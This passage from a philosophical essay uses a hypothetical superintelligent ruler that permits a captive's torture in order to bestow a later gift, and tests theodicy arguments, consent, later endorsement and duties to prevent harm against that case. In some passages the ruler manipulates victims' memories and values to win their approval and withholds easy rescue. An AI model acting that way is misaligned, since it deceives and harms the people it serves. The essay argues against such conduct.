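Swinburne's way of measuring a comparable good causes a further problem. When an action may lead to either a good state or a bad one, he multiplies the value of each by its probability and requires that the total not be negative. Suppose, setting aside the rule that nobody's freedom counts in the captive's case, that the man's freely letting her go would be worth +20. If he is 90 percent likely to do it, leaving him free is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = +10, but if he is only 50 percent likely to, the total is −30. The ruler knows what the man intends, so for the ruler the total is close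 to −80.

### Whether a superintelligence could be such a benefactor

Swinburne's God has the right to impose suffering because everything we have depends on him. A superintelligence could partly meet this condition. Suppose the ruler ran the hospital where the captive was born, taught her to read, cured her of cancer when she was ten and has kept the country at peace all her life. She owes it more than most people owe their governments.

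Being grateful to someone doesn't mean you have to suffer at his hands. If a surgeon saves your life, he doesn't acquire a right to break your arm ten years later, even for a good cause. Swinburne's first limit makes this problem worse because it counts benefits already given. If the cure was worth +500 to the captive, the ruler could inflict far more than 80 without exceeding the limit. The more good a benefactor had done people, the more he could make them suffer. Swinburne would reply that the suffering must still be the only way to a comparable good. That requirement rules out cruelty for its own sake, but it doesn't explain why an old kindness should make the torture any easier to justify.

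The comparison with parents also fails because the captive is an adult. Parents may make a girl of eight go to school, but not a woman of thirty. That leaves the comparison with the state, whose claim to its citizens' obedience rests largely on keeping them safe. The ruler kept the captive safe for years and then, in the cellar, chose not to. A state that let criminals torture its citizens because it had generous plans for them afterwards would give up much of its claim to their obedience.

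A superintelligence might one day go further and create people, perhaps as minds running on computers, and keep them in existence from moment to moment. It would then resemble Swinburne's God much more closely. But the parents in Case A also gave their child existence, and that did not entitle them to choose the surgery for her. People running on a superintelligence's computers could not move to another country or vote it out of power. If a benefactor gained more rights over people as they became more dependent on it, it would have the most rights over those least able to refuse.

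## Whether the victim's acceptance settles the matter

Being the captive's benefactor doesn't give the ruler a right to let the man torture her, but she might be able to grant that right. A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to the operation. Someone who donates bone marrow to a stranger endures pain that would be an assault if the hospital forced it on her. Even Maitzen, who thinks God may permit undeserved suffering only if it benefits the sufferer, makes an exception for people who choose to suffer. So if the captive accepts the torture in return for the gift, perhaps nobody else is entitled to object.

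The captive's acceptance could take three forms. She might consent beforehand. She might never be asked, but would have consented if she had been. Or she might endorse the bargain years later.

In *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, Singh distinguishes consent from endorsement. Consent is a transaction in which one person allows another to do something that only she would normally be free to do. Endorsement happens in one person's mind and gives nobody permission. A woman can consent under pressure to something she deplores, or be delighted by something nobody asked her about. Endorsement after the torture comes too late to permit it, so it can help the ruler's case only as evidence that the choice was a good one.

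### Asking her beforehand

Lancaster-Thomas compares God to a scientist who runs painful experiments. Such a scientist must explain the experiment, get each person's agreement first and let people leave at any time. In the Gospel of Matthew, a landowner pays latecomers the same wage as labourers who worked all day. When the all-day labourers complain, he replies that they agreed to that wage. Lancaster-Thomas points out that God can't give this answer, because nobody agreed to suffer on earth in return for heaven.

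The ruler could ask the captive for her consent before the man seizes her. But for her consent to be informed, the ruler would have to tell her that it could stop him and still give her the decades. She would surely ask for that instead.

The locked gift would give the captive a real choice, because it depends on a change in her brain that only the torture can make. Some people might accept three terrible days for decades of a much better life. Shiffrin thinks we may not impose serious harm on others to give them a pure benefit, but she allows that a person may reasonably choose such a trade for herself. If the captive chose it knowing what it involved, and the ruler promised to stop the man as soon as she asked, it would be much harder to say that the ruler wronged her, though some people think that nobody can validly agree to torture.

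The promise to stop is essential. Lancaster-Thomas doubts that anyone can understand beforehand how bad a horror will be, so the captive might not learn what she had agreed to until the first hour.

A believer might suggest that we all agreed to our sufferings before we were born and that God then wiped our memories. Lancaster-Thomas replies that we would still need a way to opt out. Suppose the ruler gets the captive's agreement and then erases her memory of it. She can't invoke a right to withdraw that she doesn't know about, but she can beg for the torture to end. If the ruler counts begging as withdrawing, it will have to step in almost at once. If it doesn't count begging, she has no way to withdraw.

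A defender could compare the captive to Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. She might likewise have told the ruler to ignore anything she said in the cellar. But Odysseus expected the song to rob him of his judgment, while the captive pleads because she has learned what the torture is like, which she needed to know when she agreed. She also cannot check whether she gave consent she has forgotten, since any ruler could tell any victim that she had once agreed.

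Lancaster-Thomas considers a reason why God might not want people to know about the bargain. If they knew that heaven was guaranteed, some would behave badly and count on forgiveness, an attitude that the philosopher T. J. Mawson calls "Bartianism", after Bart Simpson. This might explain why God never asked us, but it doesn't show that we agreed. God would also have to decide what to do with people who said no. Lancaster-Thomas suggests that he could annihilate them or keep them out of heaven, but neither fits the belief that everyone is saved. The ruler doesn't have this problem when a captive says no, because it can stop the man.

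### Consent she would have given

If heaven is so good that any rational person would accept suffering to get it, then perhaps people who suffer have, in a sense, already agreed, and God doesn't need to ask them. Lancaster-Thomas objects that inferring consent this way undermines the freedom that defenders of God usually prize.

The argument also proves too much, because if a gift of +200 shows that the captive would agree to a harm of −80, a gift of +2,000 shows that she would agree to one of −800. A rich enough kidnapper could say that his victims had agreed too. Even an open refusal would make no difference, because turning down such a good bargain would only show that she was irrational. Saying that she "would have consented" then means only that the reward is bigger than the harm.

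We sometimes rely on the consent a person would have given, as when doctors operate on someone who is unconscious. Singh says we can work this out by asking either what this particular person would agree to, given her own aims, or what any reasonable person ought to agree to. Singh thinks the clear cases all involve preventing a greater harm, which fits Shiffrin's view.

Singh tests this with an example of a pure benefit. Some tourists are asleep on a train through a rainforest when their guide sees an astonishing sunset. There is no time to wake them one by one, so the guide presses a button that sends a mild electric current through every seat. Many of us would forgive the guide, but Singh argues that this is because the shock is trivial. If the current left burns, it would be outrageous to assume that everyone would have wanted the shock, however beautiful the sunset was.

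A superintelligent ruler might know the captive well enough to predict her answer. If such predictions are right 99 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 captives it expected to agree, ten would have refused, and it would have let men torture them against their will. The other 990 didn't give it permission either. If your neighbour takes your car because he correctly predicts that you would lend it to him, he has still taken it without asking. You might excuse him if he had to get to hospital and couldn't reach you, but the ruler can reach the captive whenever it likes.

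### Being glad afterwards

The philosopher William Alston thought that a sufferer's later endorsement could help to show that God had treated her well. In *The Inductive Argument from Evil* (1991), he discusses Sue, a five-year-old girl whom a man rapes, beats and murders, and asks whether God could permit this partly for the sake of other people. Alston agrees that God would never wholly sacrifice one person for others. But he thinks that if even God could not achieve some good without Sue's suffering, God could not be faulted for permitting it, provided he also cared for her so well that she would eventually see the value and justifiability of what he had done and "joyfully endorse it", or at least have ample opportunity to do so.

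The ruler doesn't qualify, because it could have given its gift without the torture. The word "see" also matters, because Sue is supposed to see that God's decision was justifiable, and she can do so only if it was. A student doesn't make a proof valid by seeing that it is valid. In the same way, Sue's endorsement can't justify God, though it might be a sign that something else does.

Being glad of a choice later is often a sign that it was a good one. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of choosing to work on a paper instead of going to a film because one will be glad of it tomorrow. But a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way that if she has the child, she will love him and won't wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl's later gladness would be entirely reasonable, but that she should still wait.

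In another of Harman's examples, parents decide not to give their deaf baby an implant that would let him hear. Twenty years later, his deafness has done much to shape his friendships and character. His parents love the man he has become and are glad of their decision. Harman thinks they should have chosen the implant, but accepts that this is controversial.

In all these cases, people become attached to someone who did not exist, or had not yet become that person, when they made the decision. Their love makes it reasonable to prefer what happened, but they could not have had that reason at the time. Harman therefore rejects the principle that if you will reasonably prefer something later, when you are no worse placed to judge, you should prefer it now. Similarly, you might reasonably be glad of a terrible, life-changing experience afterwards because of what it taught you, even though it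 would have been unreasonable to want it beforehand.

The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love a different child, so her future gladness supports both choices. The same is true of the captive. Thirty years after the torture, she may be glad of the life she has, but if the ruler had stopped the man, she would be glad of the life she had instead.

Distance in time can also make the torture seem less bad. Harman describes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which you wake up in hospital on Sunday, unable to remember whether you had a very painful operation yesterday or are about to have a less painful one today. You would probably hope that you had the worse operation, because then it would be over. On the Thursday before, you would have chosen the milder one. So if the captive rates the torture at −250 beforehand and at −80 later, some of the difference may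 come from the torture being in the past rather than from anything she has learned about it.

Harman concludes that later gladness is usually a reason to think a choice was right. That reason may not hold if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. A captive who has a daughter after her release could easily be glad for the last two reasons. She can't wish that the events leading to her daughter's birth hadn't happened, and the woman she would have been if the ruler had rescued her now seems like a stranger.

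The philosopher R. Jay Wallace reaches a similar conclusion in *The View from Here* (2013), arguing that we can be unable to regret actions that were unjustifiable when we took them. As he explains in *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), loving someone commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for that person to exist, which means preferring, all things considered, that it happened. Our attachment to our work can have the same effect. The philosopher Bernard Williams had imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti and succeeds. The painter can't regret leaving without wishing away the work that gives his life its meaning. Wallace denies that this makes it right for the painter to have left.

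Wallace goes much further, arguing that people we love may exist only because of some past atrocity, and that our love then commits us to affirming the atrocity. Wallace calls this a modest form of nihilism, because such events can't deserve to be affirmed. If being unable to regret something were enough to justify it, many of history's worst crimes would be justified by now, because they brought together people whose descendants are glad to be alive.

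In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace distinguishes affirming something unconditionally from affirming it only given the circumstances. We are glad that firefighters rescued a family, but not that there was a fire. The captive's gratitude to the ruler for her healing may be of this second kind. Even the painter, Wallace says, can wish that he had achieved his art without abandoning his family. The captive can likewise wish that she had received the gift and had the same daughter without the three days in the cellar, and still call her life wonderful.

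She might go further and forgive the ruler. But, as Maitzen says of people in heaven, "are forgiven" doesn't mean "were justified".

### Returning the ticket

The most famous refusal of such a bargain is in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan tells his brother Alyosha about an eight-year-old serf boy who throws a stone and lames a general's favourite hound. The general has the boy stripped and sets the pack on him, and the dogs tear him to pieces in front of his mother. Ivan is willing to suppose that at the end of time there will be a harmony in which the mother embraces the general and everyone sees that God was just. He expects that he might join in the praise himself, so he wants to refuse while he still can. He says he doesn't reject God, but most respectfully returns him the ticket to that harmony.

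Ivan sees that his later self may endorse the bargain, but he declines to be bound by that endorsement. Harman's argument suggests that this is not mere stubbornness, since what he will reasonably feel at the end of time need not be what he should think now. His present outrage could also be mistaken, as he admits.

Walls, quoted by Lancaster-Thomas, asks whether it would be better for a tortured boy's life to "stand forever as a monument to heartless cruelty" than for God to repair it. Surely it would not, but Ivan could agree that God should heal the boy and still deny that the healing justifies having let the dogs loose.

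Ivan also says that the mother may forgive the general for her own grief, but has no right to forgive him for what her son suffered. Lancaster-Thomas notes that philosophers generally agree that only the victim of a wrong can forgive it. Ivan goes further and says that the mother must not forgive the child's torment even if the child does, which seems too strict. But he is surely right that she can't accept it on her son's behalf. If the man kills the captive, her husband may accept the ruler's gift for his own loss, but not for hers. The ruler's other subjects couldn't accept it for her either, even if they all voted to approve of what the ruler did.

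### What the former "comfort women" accepted and refused

Before and during the Second World War, the Japanese military ran brothels. Many of the women and girls in them, known by the euphemism "comfort women", had been brought there by force or deception. In 1995, the Japanese government set up the Asian Women's Fund to make amends to the survivors. The government held that treaties had already settled all legal claims, so the "atonement money" came from the public. According to the Fund's closing statement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2007), each woman could receive two million yen, a letter of apology from the prime minister, and medical and welfare support worth 1.2 million yen in the Philippines or three million in South Korea and Taiwan.

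Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that 285 women accepted the money, 211 of them in the Philippines, 61 in South Korea and 13 in Taiwan. Another 79 people in the Netherlands received other support.

The number who refused is harder to establish. According to the Asian Women's Fund's *Projects by country or region*, South Korea had recognised 207 survivors by November 2002, so as many as 146 did not accept, though some may have died before deciding. In 1998, the South Korean government began offering its own payment to women who vowed to refuse the Fund's, and 142 took it. Some of these 142 may also be among the 61 who accepted the Fund's payment, because the Fund made many of its payments confidentially.

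Many women objected to where the money came from. Kyeol, a Korean online magazine about the comfort women, explains that survivors and their supporters wanted the Japanese state to admit legal responsibility for a war crime and saw private donations as an insult. The main Korean campaign group also demanded that Japan punish those responsible. When members of the Fund's advisory committee met about a dozen survivors in 1996, three rejected the project outright, and many of the others said two million yen was too little to seem sincere. Yi Ok-seon, an 80-year-old survivor, told the Taipei Times (2007) that the Fund was meant "to shut the mouths of the comfort women".

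Women who accepted had their reasons too. One needed money for an operation but did not want to meet anyone from the Asian Women's Fund. When she finally met its representative, who read the prime minister's letter aloud, she wept and began to talk about what she had been through. Another, whom the Fund calls Ms. S, read the letter slowly in her room and told a friend, "The letter asks for our forgiveness. I forgive." These accounts come from the Fund, which had an interest in showing that its work had succeeded, but there is no reason to think that the women were insincere.

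Women faced pressure whether they accepted or refused the Fund's money. The first seven South Korean women to accept were harshly criticized, and campaigners left them out of a collection for the other survivors. Some women who had said they would accept withdrew under pressure. A woman who refused received about 3.5 million yen from the government and campaigners combined, while one who accepted received five million yen in money and support from the Fund. A poor woman's decision to sign the vow or take the Fund's money may therefore not show much about what she thought of either.

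Even the women who accepted gladly did not say that the brothels had been justified. The money came with a letter of apology, and Ms. S forgave Japan for a wrong. The ruler needs the captive to go much further and agree that it was right to leave her in the cellar. The women who refused also show that someone can reasonably turn down money she would benefit from when taking it would seem to concede a point that matters to her. The captive might refuse the ruler's gift for the same reason.

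### Acceptance that the ruler produces

In Alexandre Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo*, Edmond Dantès spends fourteen years in prison after Fernand Mondego, his rival in love, helps denounce him to the authorities. Lancaster-Thomas imagines that someone hypnotises Dantès into forgiving Mondego, or offers to take Dantès from his cell to paradise if he forgives him. We would not be confident in either case that Dantès had really forgiven Mondego.

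A superintelligence would have subtler methods than hypnosis. It could talk to the captive every day for years and learn which arguments move her. Without lying to her, it could introduce her to survivors who have accepted what was done to them and keep her away from those who haven't. It could edit her memory so that the torture seemed shorter than it was, or so that she remembered agreeing to it. It could change what she cares about until she felt honoured that it had chosen her. Harman mentions a drug that would make you choose terribly and be very happy with your choices, but nobody would think this happiness was a reason to take the drug.

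The better the ruler is at winning women over, the weaker the evidence their endorsement provides that a bargain was good for them. Suppose you think the bargain was equally likely to have been good or bad for the captive. Suppose also that, without the ruler's influence, 60 percent of women would endorse a bargain that was good for them and 10 percent would endorse one that was bad for them. If the captive endorses hers, you should now be about 86 percent confident that it was good for her (0.6 ÷ 0.7). But if the ruler can get 99 percent of women to endorse any bargain, good or bad, her endorsement should leave you at 50 percent.

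Her endorsement would be worth something as evidence if it met three conditions:

1. She reached it without the ruler's shaping.
2. Her memory was intact.
3. She had a live option to refuse.

It would be very hard to show that the ruler had not shaped her view, because it has provided her health care, her work and much of her company for decades. Friends and therapists influence people too, so the condition can't be that nobody influenced her. It should be that nobody chose the influences in order to get her to say yes. One way to check is to find out whether the ruler would have treated her the same way if she had been moving towards a refusal.

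A victim's memory is intact only if she remembers the pain and also knows that the ruler watched, could have stopped the man, and could have given her the same gift anyway. If she chooses to forget, the ruler can't cite her endorsement in its defence.

The victim is free to refuse only if she can condemn the ruler and still keep everything it has given her. The ruler could give her the gift irrevocably before anyone asks her opinion, and let someone it doesn't control ask her. It would also have to protect her from pressure by other people, since the South Korean women were pressured by their own side as well as by their need for money.

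Asking many victims and comparing their answers would help. The former comfort women, who had suffered similar wrongs and received similar offers, disagreed bitterly about whether to accept. If all of a ruler's victims joyfully endorsed what the ruler had let happen to them, the most likely explanation would be that it had influenced their answers.

If the captive's endorsement did meet all three conditions, it would be good evidence that her life is a great good to her and that she bears the ruler no grudge. She could also release the ruler from anything it still owes her, including an apology. But forgiving a debt doesn't show that the borrower was right not to repay it. And when the man seized her, the ruler did not have her endorsement. It could at most predict that she would be glad in the end, and the fourteen-year-old could make the same prediction about having a baby.

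## Whether a promise of repair weakens the duty to prevent

Suppose the ruler has announced that it will heal every victim of torture and then make her better off than if she had never been tortured. The captive's neighbour, who can hear her through the wall, might conclude that rescuing her would deprive her of the best decades of her life, and so do nothing. If the promise of repair justifies the ruler in standing by, it is hard to see why it shouldn't excuse the neighbour as well.

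### The vaccine and the burning child

Some believers in God face the same problem. Jordan (2004), in *Divine Love and Human Suffering*, argues that theodical individualism, the principle that God lets people suffer only if they benefit from it, would corrupt ordinary morality. In Jordan's example, Jones accepts the principle and sees Smith suffering. Jones could prevent the suffering with some effort, but he reasons that God would allow it only if it was good for Smith, and that helping might do Smith less good, so he does nothing. If Jones wants the best for Smith, he even has a reason to hurt him, because God would let him succeed only if the harm benefited Smith, and a failed attempt would leave Smith no worse off.

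Maitzen turns this into an argument that God does not exist. Its central steps are these:

1. If God exists, all undeserved and involuntary suffering must in the end produce a net benefit for the sufferer.
2. In that case, nobody has a duty to prevent such suffering, unless the duty comes entirely from God's commands.
3. People sometimes do have a duty to prevent it, and the duty does not come entirely from God's commands.
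4. So God does not exist.

Maitzen supports the second step with the example of a painful vaccine that is plentiful, benefits everyone who receives it, and works better than any gentler procedure. It is hard to see how anyone could have a duty to prevent a vaccination. For the third step, he uses a crime from 1983. Charles Rothenberg, who had lost a custody dispute, poured kerosene over his sleeping six-year-old son and set him on fire. The boy survived with third-degree burns over 90 percent of his body. Anyone who could have stopped the father easily and safely ought to have done so. But if God had made sure that the boy would benefit, letting him burn would have been like letting a nurse vaccinate him.

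God might still command people to rescue one another. Jordan objects that they would then help out of obedience rather than compassion, and Maitzen finds it puzzling that God would order us to prevent what is good for the sufferer. The ruler could likewise pass a law requiring neighbours to intervene, but if the ruler's gift went only to victims, the law would require neighbours to make people worse off.

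Maitzen (2010) describes a further consequence, which he calls "reverse triage". The worse an innocent person's suffering, the more confident a believer can be that God has allowed it for the sufferer's benefit, and the less reason there is to prevent it. The ruler's promise could reverse triage even more directly if it always gave victims two and a half times what they had lost, as it does in the captive's case, and gave nothing to people who escape harm.

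| Harm | Value of the harm | Gift | What a rescue costs the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stubbed toe | −2 | +5 | 3 |
| A broken arm | −20 | +50 | 30 |
| Three days of torture | −80 | +200 | 120 |

A neighbour who cared only about how well off people ended up would not prevent any of these harms, and if he had to prevent one, he would choose the stubbed toe.

A rescue costs the victims something only because the ruler has chosen to withhold the gift from people who escape.

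### Duties that survive the benefit

Lovering replies in *Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?* that Maitzen's second step relies on a false principle, namely that nobody can have a duty to prevent an act that benefits the person it is done to. Suppose a doctor is about to force an invasive operation on Smith, an adult with good reasons for refusing it. The operation would benefit Smith, but surely someone ought to stop the doctor.

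Lovering proposes a different principle: other things being equal, we have a duty to prevent seriously immoral acts. This explains why we should stop a father from burning his son but not a nurse from vaccinating the boy. It also explains why we might have to stop someone from forcibly vaccinating a 36-year-old man. Maitzen argues that autonomy makes no difference here, because a six-year-old's refusal of a vaccine gives nobody a duty to prevent the vaccination. Lovering answers that an adult's refusal counts for much more than a small child's.

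Lovering argues that most people accept the principle, citing the outrage at David Cash, who in 1997 did nothing to stop a friend from raping and killing a girl, Sherrice Iverson. Cash told a newspaper that he worried about himself first. People were outraged because they expected him to intervene, and Lovering thinks the best explanation is that they believed he had a duty to.

Maitzen pointed out to Lovering that the principle applies to the father only if burning the boy is immoral, and it might not be if the boy was certain to benefit. Lovering thinks ordinary morality still plainly condemns the burning, because it forbids some acts even when they would have the best results. The case of Harman's prisoner supports this view, because the Nazis wronged him by locking him up even though he was better off overall.

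Lovering's reply works just as well when the guarantor is an AI. A torturer who knows about the ruler's policy might claim to be doing the captive a favour, but the doctor who operates on Smith by force could claim the same, and the doctor has better motives. The ruler's promise doesn't make the torture less immoral, so the neighbour still has a duty to stop it.

The ruler also has a duty to prevent horrors. Lovering accepts that God has the same duty as everyone else, other things being equal, but defends God by supposing he may have a sufficient reason not to intervene. The captive's case rules out any such reason.

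However, the reply covers only immoral acts. Suppose the victim is instead a woman trapped in agony for three days under a fallen wall. Nobody is wronging her, so Lovering's principle does not require the neighbour to dig her out. If the ruler will make her better off in the end, there must be some other reason why the neighbour should help.

The vaccine example may be misleading here, because the vaccine saves the child from something worse, while the ruler's gift is a pure benefit. In Vitale's example, a boy catches a painful enhancement at school. Nobody wronged him when he caught it, but Vitale thinks his parents ought to have given him the pill. If Vitale is right, the duty to rescue the woman remains despite the ruler's promise, whether a man or a wall is hurting her.

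This answer is less useful to believers such as Stump, who thinks that God uses suffering to keep people from an even greater harm, because on that view suffering really is like a vaccine. Stump's own answer is that only God can tell how much suffering will do a particular person good, so it is reasonable for the rest of us to relieve as much as we can. Maitzen objects that this makes rescue reasonable but not obligatory. The ruler's neighbours could not give Stump's answer, because the ruler has told them exactly what each victim will receive.

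Some duties also hold even when breaking them would benefit someone, because they are owed to that person. A referee gave Maitzen an example in which you have promised John $1,000 for some work. John's uncle will leave him $1 million, but only if John doesn't have even $1,000 of his own. John hates his uncle and insists that you pay. Many people would say that you must, though he would be richer if you didn't. Maitzen answers that this duty comes from a promise, whereas the duty to save a burning child does not, and that John has chosen his loss. The point about promises is fair for a passing stranger, but the ruler governs the place where the captive lives and has undertaken to protect her, so it has a duty to her that the neighbour doesn't have.

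### Suffering that never happens

In *Ordinary morality does not imply atheism*, Byerly (2018) argues that Maitzen and others who reason like him overlook merely potential suffering, which also helps determine our duties.

A guarantee about the suffering that happens may not extend to suffering that somebody prevents. If a hospital has sent a hundred patients home untreated and they have all recovered, a doctor can't conclude that her next patient would recover too, because her colleagues may have sent home only people with trivial complaints. Similarly, God might permit only suffering that benefits the sufferer and leave people to prevent the rest. All the suffering that happens would then benefit the sufferers, but a child whom someone pulled away from a fire might otherwise have burned without any benefit to her.

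Maitzen considered a similar objection and answered that his principle about God holds necessarily, so it covers the suffering that would happen if we did nothing as well as the suffering that does happen. On this view, if the rescuer had stayed at home, God would either have made sure that the child benefited or put out the fire himself. This seems to meet the objection as stated here, though it commits Maitzen to the stronger claim about God. *Against Ryan Byerly*, a student thesis by Camesa (2022), defends a version of the argument about only actual suffering. Camesa maintains that if harms bring benefits that outweigh them, they will still do so when there are a great many of them, and that failing to prevent evil would not end in general destruction.

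That may be true if God makes up for the harms, since he can't run out of anything, but a machine can. Suppose the ruler can spend 20,000 a year on gifts, and in a normal year there are 100 captives. Each receives 200 and ends up at +120. Then the ruler announces its policy. Some men who had held back because they didn't want to ruin anyone's life now tell themselves that they won't be ruining one, and others see that the ruler won't stop them. If there are 400 captives the following year, each receives 50 and ends up at −30. With more than 250 captives, the ruler can't fully make up for the torture.

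Attention to potential suffering matters more when the guarantor is an AI and wrongdoers know its policy. Even if the ruler could have kept its promise to every past victim, it may be unable to keep it to the new victims that the promise creates. The neighbour should also consider how wrongdoers respond, because men who see that neighbours will break down doors have another reason to hold back.

A ruler with unlimited resources, however, could bring all 400 captives to +120, and by that measure the announcement would have done good. Most people would take this as a sign that the measure is flawed. It also shows that the argument from potential suffering can't by itself defend the duty to rescue, and that we still need something like Lovering's principle or a limit on harming people for pure benefits.

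### Sterba's requirements and Walls's reply

James Sterba begins with the duty to prevent and asks whether God could be exempt from it. As Lancaster-Thomas reports, he lays down three requirements for a good and powerful agent. They all concern the serious, and especially the horrendous, consequences of immoral acts:

- Prevent such consequences when this is necessary, easy and violates nobody's rights.
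- Do not permit them simply to give other people goods that those people would morally prefer not to have.
- Do not permit them in order to give the victims goods they have no right to, when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing those goods.

These requirements rest on the Pauline Principle, the old rule that we should not do evil so that good may come of it. Sterba extends the rule to deliberately permitting horrors.

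The ruler breaks the requirement to prevent, because it could stop the man easily and without violating anyone's rights. It also breaks the rule about goods for victims, because it could give the captive her decades in other ways. Appealing to the million strangers her courage might inspire would conflict with the rule about goods for other people, since decent strangers would rather go without the inspiration than have her tortured for it.

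The locked gift, which the ruler can give only through the torture, is a harder case. In *Sixteen Contributors*, Sterba (2021) reads the rule about goods for victims as excluding even goods that logically depend on God's permitting horrors. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rule's wording, which applies only when there are other ways to provide the good. But the requirement to prevent makes no exception for benefits of any kind, so a ruler who allowed the torture to give a locked gift would still violate it.

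These requirements would leave people a good deal of freedom. They concern the consequences of immoral acts, so the ruler need not interfere with the man's thoughts. The ruler could let him plan and drive to the captive's house, and then keep her door locked. The philosopher William Hasker objects that a God who prevented so much evil would run a "moral kindergarten", in which people form their characters by squabbling over toys and an adult steps in before anyone gets seriously hurt.

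Sterba replies with a story that is also about neighbours who rely on someone more powerful. You once tried to prevent a horror, and God made up for what you couldn't manage. Now you see men dragging a small boy into a car. You could scream or pull him away, but you do nothing because you assume God will deal with it. Miles away, police stop the car for a broken tail light and free the boy, who is terrified but alive. God has prevented the horror but left you responsible for the boy's terror. Sterba thinks God should prevent both, but that even this arrangement would be much better than our world, and nothing like a kindergarten. A ruler that wanted people to keep looking after one another could adopt the same policy without leaving anyone to three days of torture.

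In *Heaven and the Goodness of God*, Jerry Walls assumes that human freedom is good and that its abuse accounts for much of the world's evil. He then argues that God can restore even the boy whom the general's dogs tore apart, and that God's goodness will be vindicated in the end. Walls does not mainly try to find a flaw in Sterba's argument, but Lancaster-Thomas takes his position to imply that Sterba's requirements do not bind God, because heaven is reward enough.

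The two philosophers disagree less about repair than this suggests. Walls thinks that anyone who cares about the boy should hope that God will heal him. Sterba can hope so too, since his argument is about whether God could exist, not whether it would be good if he did. They disagree about how to judge God's decision not to stop the dogs. Sterba judges it by what God knew and could do at the time, while Walls looks back from the end of the story, when the boy's life has become beautiful. Even if that life is as beautiful as Walls says, one can still ask why God did not both stop the dogs and give the boy a beautiful life.

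To answer that, Walls would have to appeal to freedom. Maitzen replies that ordinary morality can require a bystander to stop someone from torturing a child even though this restricts the torturer's free will, especially if the bystander is God, who never risks anything by intervening. He also quotes the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who thinks that an evildoer's freedom is a "weightless consideration", not merely one that other considerations outweigh. A defender of God might worry that if God stops one torturer, he must stop everybody who is about to cause any pain, which would leave us hardly any freedom. Sterba's requirements suggest a limit, because they single out serious harms. The ruler in the captive's case cannot appeal to freedom at all, so it can use only the part of Walls's view that concerns repair, which doesn't answer Sterba.

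### How the law ranks prevention and repair

Courts often decide whether to prevent a harm or make someone pay for it afterwards. In English and American law, a judge may grant an injunction, an order to stop doing something or not to start, where damages would be an inadequate remedy. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that anyone who wants a permanent injunction must show an irreparable injury for which remedies such as money are inadequate. A court must also consider the hardship to each side and the public interest.

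Awarding damages instead of an injunction does not mean that the defendant did nothing wrong, though a defender of the ruler might take it to mean that a judge should let a harm go ahead if compensation would be adequate. English judges have also been reluctant to let people buy permission to harm others. In *Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting Co* (1895), where an electricity company's engines were shaking a nearby pub, Lord Justice Lindley said that a court should not let a wrong continue "simply because the wrongdoer is able and willing to pay".

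The judge A. L. Smith suggested that damages could replace an injunction if the injury was small, a court could estimate it in money, a small payment would make up for it, and an injunction would be oppressive to the defendant. In *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), the UK Supreme Court told judges to be more flexible, but no plausible reading of the rule would let damages replace an injunction against torture.

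Payment sometimes takes the place of prevention. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), dust and vibration from a cement plant were damaging its neighbours' property. New York's highest court agreed to lift an injunction once the company had paid them for the permanent damage. Their losses came to $185,000, while the plant was an investment of more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The court accepted payment because prevention would have cost so much. That puts the company in a position like that of Pruss's archer, but unlike that of the ruler, who could prevent the harm without a comparable loss.

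The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. Under the Articles, a state that breaks an international obligation must end any continuing breach and make full reparation for the injury. Under Article 29, it also has a "continued duty" to perform the obligation it broke. For example, a government that lets a mob storm an embassy must still protect the embassy from later attacks, even if it pays for the damage. Under Article 14, the breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts for as long as the event continues and remains contrary to that duty.

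Article 29 applies to a state that has already breached its duty, so it doesn't directly settle whether a promise of reparation could excuse a breach in advance. But if paying in full doesn't release a state from its duty, it would be strange if promising to pay did.

The International Court of Justice treated a failure to prevent genocide as a separate wrong in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The Court found that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent this genocide, though it had neither committed it nor been complicit in it. A state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide, even if it does not succeed, and the duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. How much it must do depends largely on its capacity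 to influence the people likely to commit the crime. By that standard, a ruler who knew what a perpetrator intended and could stop him at will would have the most demanding duty.

The Court awarded Bosnia no financial compensation for this breach because it could not conclude that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. It considered a formal declaration of the breach appropriate satisfaction. Serbia had therefore done wrong by not trying to prevent the genocide. The judgment would make no sense if the duty to prevent were only a duty to prevent or pay.

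### Whether anyone who can repair must also prevent

Not everyone who can repair a harm ought to have prevented it, even though prevention is usually easier than repair. A machine that can regrow nerves, for example, can presumably also lock a door to prevent an injury.

People who repair harms often could not have foreseen them. A surgeon who rebuilds a cyclist's knee had no idea that morning that the cyclist would fall. The ruler can foresee far more than a surgeon, but looking for every possible horror would be intrusive, because it might have to watch every bedroom and read every diary. Suppose people who value their privacy ask the ruler not to do this, it promises not to, and a man then tortures a woman in a house it doesn't watch. The ruler should help her afterwards, but it is far from obvious that it wronged her by keeping its promise. This case is different from one in which a ruler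 switches off its cameras so that nobody can blame it.

Sometimes the repairer could not have acted in time. A ruler first switched on in 2040 may be able to heal a woman who was tortured in 2030, but it could not have saved her. If it learns of an attack at nine o'clock and its nearest drone is fifteen minutes away, it has a duty to stop the attack at a quarter past nine, but it isn't to blame for what happened before then.

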